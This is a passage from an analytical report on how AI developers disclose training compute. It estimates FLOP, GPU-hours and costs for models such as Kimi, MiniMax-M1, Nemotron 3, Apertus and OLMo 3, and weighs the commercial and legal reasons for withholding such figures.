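| Ministral 3 14B | 0.8 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 57% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 100% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.2 to 0.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 267% |

For the smallest model, running the teacher takes far more compute than training the student.

Gemma models also learn from a teacher's predictions, but they start with random parameters, whereas Ministral's parameters come from Mistral Small 3.1. The larger model's pretraining is therefore part of how Mistral made the small ones, and comparing "1 to 3 trillion tokens" with Qwen3's 36 trillion leaves it out. To include it, outsiders would need the training compute of Mistral Small 3.1, which the Ministral paper doesn't give. The method may well take less compute for a company that already has the 24-billion-parameter model, but that doesn't mean anyone could build a Ministral from scratch with 10^23 FLOP.

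### Kimi and GLM

Other Chinese developers have mostly disclosed model size and training tokens but not GPU hours, as in the earlier Qwen releases. These developers include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes GLM.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (outside estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
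| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | About 15 trillion more | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP in all |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Kimi K2.5 shows why outsiders need to know where a model started. Moonshot built it by continuing K2's pretraining, with the same parameter counts. Counting only the 15 trillion tokens in K2.5's own description would give half the true total. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 may likewise share GLM-5's pretraining. The Gemma 4 report, in its comparison with rival models, lists both at GLM-5's size, 744 billion parameters with 40 billion active, but matching sizes don't prove shared pretraining.

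Moonshot reported training K2 on NVIDIA's H800s without giving the number of chips or the hours. In November 2025 the broadcaster CNBC reported that K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's staff replied in a public question-and-answer session that the number wasn't official, and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it was research and experiments. The figure is about right for K2's pretraining alone, but too low to include the work before and after it. At $2 per hour, $4.6 million would buy 2.3 million H800-hours, and pretraining K2 in that time would require 36 per cent utilisation, close to what DeepSeek achieved with V3 on the same chip.

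Z.ai used to disclose more. In 2022 the company and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B and reported the number of tokens (400 billion), the chips (768 A100s) and the dates of the run, which lasted about 60 days. That makes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, and the formula gives 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 25 per cent utilisation. Outsiders can't do this calculation for GLM-4.5 or GLM-5.

### MiniMax's price for reinforcement learning

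MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its video and language models, published the clearest cost figure in this group. Its reasoning model MiniMax-M1, from June 2025, has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. The company reported that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost about $534,700 to rent.

512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours = 258,000 GPU-hours

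The price works out to $2.07 per hour, so the three parts of the statement are consistent. The run took about 1.8 times as many hours as DeepSeek reported for all of R1's reasoning work, on the same type of chip.

The FLOP total is much less certain, as it was for R1. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text of their analysis, and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At peak speed the chips would have performed 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the full range of 1 to 20 per cent gives 9 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

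The $534,700 also covers only a small part of M1's training. MiniMax pretrained the underlying model on about 11.4 trillion tokens, then on another 7.5 trillion, before reinforcement learning. The formula gives 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the two pretraining stages together, at least 28 times the compute used for reinforcement learning.

MiniMax has since become less open about its data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* notes that its later MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, like Qwen3.8, came out without a total pretraining token count.

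### Spending in the prospectuses

Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and in their prospectuses they disclosed what they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu extracted the figures. The last column shows these figures divided by the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that their analysis assumes.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Equivalent chip-hours |
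|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 47 to 94 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 72 to 144 million |

These are far larger than any figure that either company has given for a model. The M1 reinforcement learning run cost less than 0.4 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research computing that year. Based on Denain and Wu's estimated shares, the final training runs for all released models cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

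The two totals cover slightly different spending. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so its total should be complete. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its total covers only fees to outside providers. Z.ai therefore spent more than its total shows, though Denain and Wu judge from the company's disclosures that it relied mainly on outside providers.

Readers also can't divide a prospectus figure among models without the details that the technical reports leave out. The $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in the year covered language, speech and video models. The company's final-run share is so uncertain because of one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its training cost $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is more than a third of the year's total.

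## Releases with open data and code: NVIDIA, IBM and research projects

Mistral, Google and Alibaba release weights but keep their training data and code. Developers that also publish data and code make it easier to work out a model's training compute, but many of them still don't state the figure. The audit by Islam and Zaman gives separate counts for its open-weight and fully open entries:

| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Fully open entries (of 14) |
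|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Compute provider | 6 | 11 |
| FLOP total, with method | 0 | 2 |
| Duration, with hardware hours | 1 | 1 |

Fully open projects named their chips about twice as often as the others, and named their provider more than three times as often. NVIDIA and IBM, which the audit doesn't cover, also publish an unusual amount about how they build their models.

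### NVIDIA's Nemotron 3

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, notes that most of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. It names Nemotron, from NVIDIA, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, as rare American exceptions.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which announced the current Nemotron family, calls the models "open and transparent" and promises the weights, the training recipes and more than 10 trillion tokens of data. NVIDIA's summary page, *LLM Info*, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of published pretraining data, about 50 million post-training examples and 55 reinforcement learning environments.

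The family has three main sizes. The parameter counts below come from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (outside estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
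| Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

These estimates should be fairly good for pretraining, because Nemotron models use little attention: only 6 of Nano's 52 layers are attention layers.

NVIDIA discloses much less about hardware. In its model card for Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) describes four stages of training and names the software for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Neither this description nor the technical report's sections on Ultra's architecture, number format, data and training settings include a chip count, GPU-hours, FLOP total or energy use. The GPUs listed in the card are the minimum needed to run the model. The card also dates the model "December 2025 - April 2026", which looks like a training period but can't be quite right, because some of the post-training data is from May.

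NVIDIA trained Ultra mostly with 4-bit numbers. Its chips have supported 4-bit arithmetic in hardware since the Blackwell generation, so it probably used Blackwells or newer chips for the training. Reflection's Beam needed 3.2 million GPU-hours for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and at that rate Ultra would have taken about 6.4 million. Faster 4-bit arithmetic may have cut this considerably, but it's impossible to tell by how much without the actual GPU-hours.

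The report is more precise about experiments. To check that 4-bit training wasn't harming the model, NVIDIA copied it at three points during pretraining and trained each copy on 74 billion tokens with 16-bit numbers. The formula gives about 7 × 10^22 FLOP for the three runs, or 1 per cent of the main one. Post-training compute is harder to estimate. Like DeepSeek with V4, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers and used them to train the final model, and none of that compute is in the table.

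### What the published data can and can't settle

Published data doesn't necessarily reveal how many tokens a model was trained on, because developers often train on the same text more than once. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b* (2025), the model card for Nano, lists 10.6 trillion tokens of training data across 141 datasets but reports training on about 25 trillion. An outsider who estimated compute from the size of the datasets would get 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the estimate in the table. NVIDIA has also released only "major portions" of the pretraining data, so readers still depend on the stated token count.

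*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes another team's attempt to repeat an earlier NVIDIA experiment, which tested 4-bit training on an 8-billion-parameter model. The team could copy the architecture, batch size and training schedule exactly. It couldn't get NVIDIA's training data or the proportions in which NVIDIA had mixed it, so it used data from the fully open OLMo project. It also had to choose its own number of processors, because NVIDIA hadn't disclosed one. Readers can still estimate the training compute from the model's size and its 1 trillion training tokens, both of which NVIDIA disclosed, but they can't work out how long NVIDIA's run took.

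Without GPU-hours, training costs also have to be estimated indirectly. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a Hugging Face study of training costs, estimates that Nano cost $1.3 million to train. The study starts from OLMo 3, whose developer published its training time, and scales up by token count to get $16 million for Qwen3-32B. It then uses Alibaba's comparison of that model with Qwen3-30B-A3B to estimate the second model's cost, and scales that estimate to Nano. The study adds that the true cost may be lower because NVIDIA reportedly trained Nano at lower precision, but the paper on the Nemotron 3 family mentions 4-bit training only for Super and Ultra.

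American developers of open-weight models have no common practice for disclosing training compute. Reflection gave enough detail about Beam for outsiders to check its compute in two ways, while Meta gave neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours for Muse Spark Open. According to the Hugging Face study, the start-up Arcee disclosed a total cost of under $20 million for Trinity-Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. That total includes data and staff as well as computing, so outsiders can't tell how much was spent on chips.

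### IBM's Granite

IBM has disclosed more about compute than NVIDIA, partly because it took part in the 2025 Transparency Index and NVIDIA didn't. IBM scored 95 out of 100, which Wan and colleagues report is the highest score in the Index's history. They also credit IBM with six disclosures that no other company made.

IBM received full marks for compute, which means it gave a FLOP total for Granite 3.3's final training run and another that includes experiments. Hardly any other developer of open-weight models has published a total that includes experiments, and outsiders can't derive one from the weights, the token count or the training data.

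IBM had already published details of the training time, hardware or cost for some earlier models. Using these details, the Hugging Face study puts the cost of training Granite 3.0-8B at $1.7 million. That is about 850,000 GPU-hours if the study used the same price as for OLMo 3, $2 per H100-hour. The study estimates $4.5 million for Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, but had to extrapolate from the amount of training data because Alibaba did not publish training hours.

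### What fully open projects report

Most fully open projects are run by universities, non-profit organisations or public institutions, and they differ widely in what they report. Pythia, an early set of models for research, met 17 of the audit's 24 criteria but not those for a FLOP total or duration. The two Marin models and LLM360's first K2 earned credit only for disclosing their chips and provider, and K2 V2 earned no compute points.

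Several projects have reported energy use in more detail than companies do. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reviews this work. For BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, researchers counted the electricity used in training, the power drawn by idle machines and the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. The reports on OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 gave electricity use for each model, and the OLMo 2 report also gave water use. These figures all cover only the final training run.

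Hugging Face's SmolLM models are also fully open, although a company makes them. The Hugging Face study lists SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 among the few small models whose developers disclosed training time, hardware or cost, and gives $250,000 as the cost of training SmolLM2.

The clearest FLOP total comes from Apertus, a Swiss project that trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on a public supercomputer. *Apertus* (2025) gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, and explains the calculation in an appendix. The usual formula gives a similar result:

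6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The stated total is 7 per cent higher, and attention computation could easily account for the gap. The total is about the same as the estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra and twice that for DeepSeek-V3, so fully open projects report compute even when the amounts are large.

Islam and Zaman gave Apertus no credit for its FLOP total, although the Apertus report includes both a number and a method. They may have missed the appendix. If so, they should have counted three fully open entries with an acceptable total instead of two.

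The Apertus report gives around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, but notes that this is too low because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. It also estimates that a team with a working setup could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That would be 8.8 million GPU-hours, almost 50 per cent more. The chips have about the same peak speed as an H100, so utilisation is 32 per cent with the lower figure and 21 per cent with the higher one.

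The energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours must be based on the 90-day estimate. At the assumed 560 watts per chip module, 8.8 million hours come to 5 gigawatt-hours, while 6 million hours come to only 3.4.

In October 2026 the project published *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes further training of both models. The logged runs took roughly 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours. According to the report, these figures exclude some unlogged phases, post-training, evaluation, experiments, and time when reserved chips sat idle. The report also gives the whole project's allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, of which the logged runs account for about 22 per cent. The remainder includes post-training and the unlogged phases as well as experiments, but the allocation gives readers a rough upper limit on the project's compute, which very few developers provide.

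### OLMo 3, stage by stage

The best-documented model family is OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It has dense models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons before answering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the weights, data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs with their paper *Olmo 3* (2025).

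Their account of costs follows the calendar. Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the project, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model:

- Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on all 1,024.
- Midtraining, a short stage on higher-quality data, took about 1.5 days. Ai2 trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each and merged them.
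- Extending the model to longer texts took about one more day.
- Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings, evaluations, and at least a day lost to unstable hardware or software.

At $2 per GPU-hour, 56 days on the full cluster would cost $2.75 million. This doesn't include OLMo 3.1 Think, an improved version for which Ai2 continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000.

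The 56 days also exclude most of the research. Ai2 worked out its training recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one. Morrison and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OLMo 3, later counted the GPU-hours for both sizes, separating the final runs from development, which includes experiments, searches for good settings and failed runs.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development share |
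|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

(Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.)

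The most striking case is midtraining, where finding the right mixture of data took 39 times as many hours as the final runs. For an earlier set of Ai2 models, development took only about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages, each with its own settings to test.

The final runs' share, 17.8 per cent, falls within the 10 to 23 per cent that Denain and Wu estimated from three companies' spending. The match is encouraging because the first figure comes from measured hours and the second from financial accounts. The gap between final runs and development should be smaller in FLOP than in hours, because experiments use chips less efficiently, although Morrison and colleagues suggest it would be larger.

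The table also excludes 4.9 million hours of data generation on AMD processors. Ai2 used the American supercomputer Frontier to write synthetic text and to filter out questions that were too easy for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately because the AMD processors and H100s do different amounts of work in an hour.

### Why reasoning takes so many hours

The OLMo 3 figures make it possible to compare GPU-hours with operations for reinforcement learning, which the companies' disclosures rarely allow. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, this stage took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 9 per cent as many as pretraining. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of its own answers. At 10 operations per parameter per token, the count used earlier for this kind of training, that is:

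10 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9) = 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about 0.6 per cent of the pretraining compute and implies a utilisation of less than 2 per cent. The true utilisation is somewhat higher, because the model also generated answers that Ai2 didn't use for training. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation would still overestimate the compute many times over.

Utilisation was low because the chips that updated the model sat idle roughly three quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to generate answers. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding update.

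Power measurements show the same pattern. Each GPU drew 620 to 649 watts in OLMo 3's pretraining, but the GPUs updating the model in reinforcement learning drew only 130 to 220 watts. Meta assumed in its Llama reports that every GPU ran at full power, which is 700 watts for an H100. For OLMo 3, that assumption would overstate the energy used in pretraining by about a tenth and the energy used by the updating GPUs by a factor of three to five.

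Morrison and colleagues estimate that OLMo 3 used 12.3 gigawatt-hours in total, including 1.9 for the final runs. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for Apertus, because Ai2's researchers multiplied the GPUs' energy by about 2.1 to cover servers, networking and cooling, while the Apertus team counted only the chip modules. Without the multiplier, the estimate for OLMo 3's final runs is about 0.9 gigawatt-hours.

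### The missing FLOP total

Despite all this detail, Islam and Zaman gave OLMo 3 only one of four compute points. Unlike OLMo 2, it earned the point for disclosing its chips, but it lost the points for a FLOP total and the compute provider.

The lost FLOP point is fair under the criterion, since the account of costs in *Olmo 3* uses days and dollars, and Morrison and colleagues report GPU-hours and energy. But a reader can recover the total for the 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining in a few minutes:

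6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) = 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

Ettinger and colleagues also published the training speed, which gives a second estimate. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second at 41 per cent utilisation. That is 4.05 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 2.07 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Multiplying by 5.5 trillion tokens gives 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 8 per cent higher than the first estimate, probably because Ai2's utilisation figure counts attention. Midtraining and the extension to longer texts add 300 billion tokens, or about 5 per cent.

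Elapsed time would give a less accurate estimate of training compute. Pretraining took 977,000 GPU-hours according to the dates, and at 41 per cent utilisation the chips would have performed 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 25 per cent too high, because the dates include crashes and slow periods. At full speed, the run would have needed only 780,000 GPU-hours.

Morrison and colleagues label this run "6T", the approximate size of the dataset that Ai2 prepared, but Ai2 stopped training the larger model early, at 5.5 trillion tokens. Using 6 trillion would add 9 per cent to the estimate. Readers can check the token count against the released logs, which should show roughly 690,000 training steps at about 8 million tokens per step. To calculate the compute used for attention exactly, they can use the released code and the paper's description of the design, in which three out of every four layers look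 back at most 4,096 tokens.

The logs and code cover the models that Ai2 released, so they can't replace a stated figure for development. More than four fifths of the GPU-hours went into work before or around those models' final runs, and Morrison and colleagues had to add up those hours from Ai2's own records. They recommend that developers publish at least a multiplier, such as "development took 4.6 times as long as the final runs", which is the figure for OLMo 3.

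The provider point is more debatable. *Olmo 3* describes the cluster in its account of costs but doesn't name the host there. Morrison and colleagues identify the cluster as Jupiter, which Cirrascale hosts in Texas. Their paper came out in May 2026, three months before the audit's search closed. The auditors accepted official documents connected with a release, and could reasonably have counted a paper by members of the OLMo team. They could also have given credit for duration, since the two papers together state the days, the GPU-hours and the type of chip. On that reading, OLMo 3 would have three points out of four, and would lack only a figure that any reader can calculate by multiplication.

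### Public funding and research aims

Public funding might explain why some fully open projects report so much about their compute. Operators of shared supercomputers allocate hours to each project, so a team has a total on record before it writes its report. *Apertus 1.5*, for example, could state the 9 million allocated hours without reconstructing them from years of experiments. Publicly funded teams also have a reason to account for what they used.

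OLMo 3 fits this explanation less well. Ai2 trained it on a commercially hosted cluster and used a public supercomputer only to generate data. The US National Science Foundation supported the paper by Morrison and colleagues, but nothing in the paper suggests that the grants required them to publish GPU-hours. IBM and Reflection also disclosed a great deal without public computing.

Research aims seem to matter more. Ettinger and colleagues argue that an open release should cover every step of building a model, so that others can study or change any part of it. They reported elapsed time because they thought a single dollar figure, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, would be less representative of what training requires. Morrison and colleagues wanted to measure environmental harm, which required hours and power readings for both failed and successful runs.

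The fullest disclosures therefore depend on individual researchers. OLMo 3's development hours appeared in a separate three-author paper about five months after the main report. A project without someone interested in energy or cost might release just as much data and code but never add up its GPU-hours. K2 V2 may be an example. It met the audit's criteria for data and code, but its developers lost credit on the chips and the provider, both of which they had named for the first K2.

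## Commercial reasons for publishing or withholding compute

Companies seldom explain why they omit training compute, and most explanations on record come from developers of closed models. Outsiders usually have to infer an open-weight developer's motives from what it publishes and when it stops publishing.

### Reasons that companies have given

OpenAI gave the best-known explanation for withholding compute when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its two main reasons, as Stanford CRFM noted that year, but didn't explain how a rival would use a compute total. It had been much more open about Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, releasing the weights and many details.

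*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies cited legal exposure as a reason for withholding information about data, and trade secrets as a reason for withholding details of the model. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues report that Google cited trade secrecy as its reason for not disclosing a FLOP total.

Seven companies declined to take part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy. These are reasons for not answering a hundred questions, so they are weak evidence about compute. The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the results. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, and IBM and Writer were the only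 companies with full marks for compute.

Anthropic has been more specific about the commercial risk. In autumn 2026 the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason applies to research evidence in general, but a company may still disclose fairly strategic information about compute when it has a reason to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing, which it published to help the public follow the pace of AI development.

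### The argument from competition

None of these statements spells out how a published compute figure would hurt the company. The argument presumably goes like this:

1. Training compute shows what a model cost, how efficiently the developer trained it, and where the developer is putting its resources.
2. Rivals can use this information to catch up or to compete on price.
3. Publishing it therefore harms the developer.

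Whether the first premise is true depends on which figure the developer publishes. A FLOP total for the final run shows how large the run was, but not how efficient it was or what else the developer was working on. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming that companies pay for a model's computing about three months before its release. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion in research computing spending.

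Even if these companies published a compute total for every final run, outsiders would know nothing about the other three quarters or more of their research computing, which reflects most of their strategy. Rivals would learn more from a total that includes experiments, like the one IBM gave the Index, so the case for keeping that kind of total secret is stronger.

Denain and Wu's discussion of how companies catch up gives some support to the second premise. If most spending goes on finding out what works, a rival that already knows can skip much of the search and get similar results for a fraction of the cost. It can learn from papers, rumours, a leading model's outputs, or just from knowing that something is possible. A surprisingly low compute figure helps rivals in this last way, by showing that an approach is worth copying.

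If followers save money this way, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than the leaders do. The evidence is mixed. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5, which includes OpenAI's 9.6.

A rival that wants to save on experiments needs the training recipe more than the compute total. DeepSeek's V4 report gives much of the recipe but no GPU-hours. If DeepSeek left out the hours to avoid helping rivals, it withheld the less useful information. Competition is a more plausible reason for the omissions in Mistral's early papers, which left out the amount of training data as well as the hardware.

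Rivals also learn little more about an open-weight model's price from its training compute. Anyone can download the model and measure what it costs to run, and that cost matters more for pricing than what the developer has already spent on training.

The claim that publishing compute harms the developer is hard to test because nobody can observe which experiments a rival skipped because of it. But releasing the weights gives rivals far more than a compute figure would. And when the Index team asked companies for reports in 2024, several disclosed FLOP totals and hardware for the first time, so they can't have expected much harm from doing so.

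A simpler explanation for many of the omissions is that companies gain nothing by disclosing compute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. A company in that position could leave out GPU-hours even if it weren't worried about competitors.

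### What rivals can already estimate

The main objection to the competition argument is that secrecy about compute achieves little when a developer publishes the model's size and token count, because rivals can estimate training compute from those two figures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) likewise notes that dataset size gives a general idea of training compute, though not of the resources used for development.

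GPU-hours would still tell a rival something new. Take the invented model from the first section, which took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual range because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100. With their hourly prices and chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, a rival would get these results:

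| What the rival knows | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size and tokens | 0.95 to 2.2 million | $1.4 million to $6.7 million |
| Size, tokens and GPU-hours | 1 million | $1.5 million to $3 million |

Even when the FLOP total is known exactly, the highest cost estimate is almost five times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely because they combine the best utilisation with the lowest price, or the worst utilisation with the highest price. Publishing the GPU-hours narrows the range to a factor of two, which comes entirely from uncertainty about the price. The GPU-hours also show that the developer achieved 33 per cent utilisation, near the top of the assumed range.

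If the developer had reported 2 million GPU-hours for the same model, the rival would know that the chip time had doubled but not why. The chips might have run at half the speed, or the total might include failed runs or reinforcement learning. Only a breakdown by stage, like the one for DeepSeek-V3, would help distinguish these causes.

GPU-hours would be most informative about post-training, where outsiders know little about utilisation. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent. The geometric means of these ranges are about 10 and 3 per cent, so the same number of operations would take about three times as many GPU-hours under the second assumption. OLMo 3's figures imply utilisation of less than 2 per cent, which only the second range includes.

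GPU-hours therefore reveal things that the usual estimate misses, but it's less clear that rivals could use them. A high utilisation figure shows that a certain speed is possible, but not how to reach it. A low one, like the 23 to 26 per cent for Llama 4, gives rivals nothing to copy, though it could embarrass the developer in front of investors. Avoiding embarrassment may be the stronger motive for withholding such figures, and companies are unlikely to admit to it.

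The objection has also weakened over time. Alibaba and Google no longer give token counts for their main open-weight models, and Meta gave none for Muse Spark Open, so rivals can't estimate these models' compute in the usual way. The companies could be omitting token counts to hide compute, but they could also be trying to limit legal risk. Token counts are information about data, and companies told the Index in 2024 that openness about data exposed them to legal risk.

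### Estimates without a known size

Outsiders estimate training compute less accurately when they don't know a model's size either. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic doesn't publish these models' sizes or training token counts, so outsiders have to infer both from clues such as price.

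One such estimate appears in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic had trained them on 120 tokens per parameter. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov lowered these guesses to 450 billion and 60:

Before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

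After: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter count enters this calculation twice, because the token count is also a guess based on the model's size. Overestimating the size by 44 per cent is enough to double the result, and the other doubling comes from the tokens per parameter. Nesov chose the new numbers partly to fit Anthropic's disclosure, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

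Kaplan was warning about estimates that rest on several guesses at once, especially if many people make the same guesses. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, which removes the largest source of this error, so his statement is not evidence that the estimates for models such as Qwen3.8 are too high.

The statement also gives only an upper limit for "most" of the models, not a figure for each, and Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it. Kaplan used it in a policy argument, to explain why total training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, adds that Anthropic had been calling since June for a lower compute threshold in regulation.

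### Publishing a figure because it is low

Anthropic had volunteered a low figure before. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, a writer said the company had contacted them about an article and told them that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

Developers of open-weight models also publicize how little money or compute their training took. DeepSeek published a cost of $5.6 million for V3, and MiniMax published $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning. Alibaba gives no totals but has published several ratios showing that a new Qwen model took less compute than an older one. A low figure is good advertising for a company with fewer chips than its rivals. DeepSeek stopped reporting GPU-hours with V4-Pro, which took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. The timing fits this motive, although DeepSeek may have had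 other reasons.

Some disclosures don't follow this pattern. Meta's total for Llama 3.1 was impressive because it was large. The OLMo 3 and Apertus papers report hours lost to failures, which made the projects look more expensive.

If developers are more likely to publish low compute figures than high ones, the public record will understate how much compute training takes. Suppose five developers reach the same test score with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the two that used the least publish their totals. The average of the published figures is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the average for all five.

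The error can then spread to estimates for other models. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores relies on models whose compute is known. If those models are unusually efficient, the method will give estimates too low for the rest. Kaplan reported errors in the opposite direction for Claude, so this bias can't have been the main problem in Claude's case. Its size for other models is unknown.

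A developer can also make a figure look low by choosing what it covers. MiniMax's $534,700 figure for M1, for example, excludes the model's much larger pretraining. Competitors know from their own spending what the other stages cost, so a partial figure is more likely to mislead the public than to mislead them.

Compute figures are more trustworthy when a developer publishes them for every release in the same format. Meta's model cards listed GPU-hours for each Llama generation, including Llama 4, where the hours implied poor utilisation. A company publishing only its best results would probably have omitted the Llama 4 figure.

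### Contracts with cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips may not be free to disclose everything about them, and it may not know details such as the energy its training used unless the cloud provider supplies them. Wan and colleagues changed the Index's rules in 2025 to allow for this. On several indicators, a company can now earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming who has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation.

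A company bound by such a contract can therefore gain credit easily. OpenAI submitted its own report but still scored zero on compute.

Confidentiality terms in rental contracts might explain why some developers withhold prices, chip counts or energy use, but renting doesn't always prevent disclosure. MiniMax rents all its research computing and still published the number of chips, the duration and the rental cost of M1's reinforcement learning run. Google trains its models on its own chips, so such terms can't explain why Gemma's training time is missing. A contract for chips also wouldn't normally stop a developer from publishing its token count, which it knows without asking the provider.

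## Legal reasons: what must be reported, and to whom

Under the EU's AI Act, many developers have to record their training compute, but they have to disclose it only to regulators. In American laws, compute has mostly determined which developers are covered. In both places, a developer can obey the law without publishing its training compute.

### The EU's duty to document compute

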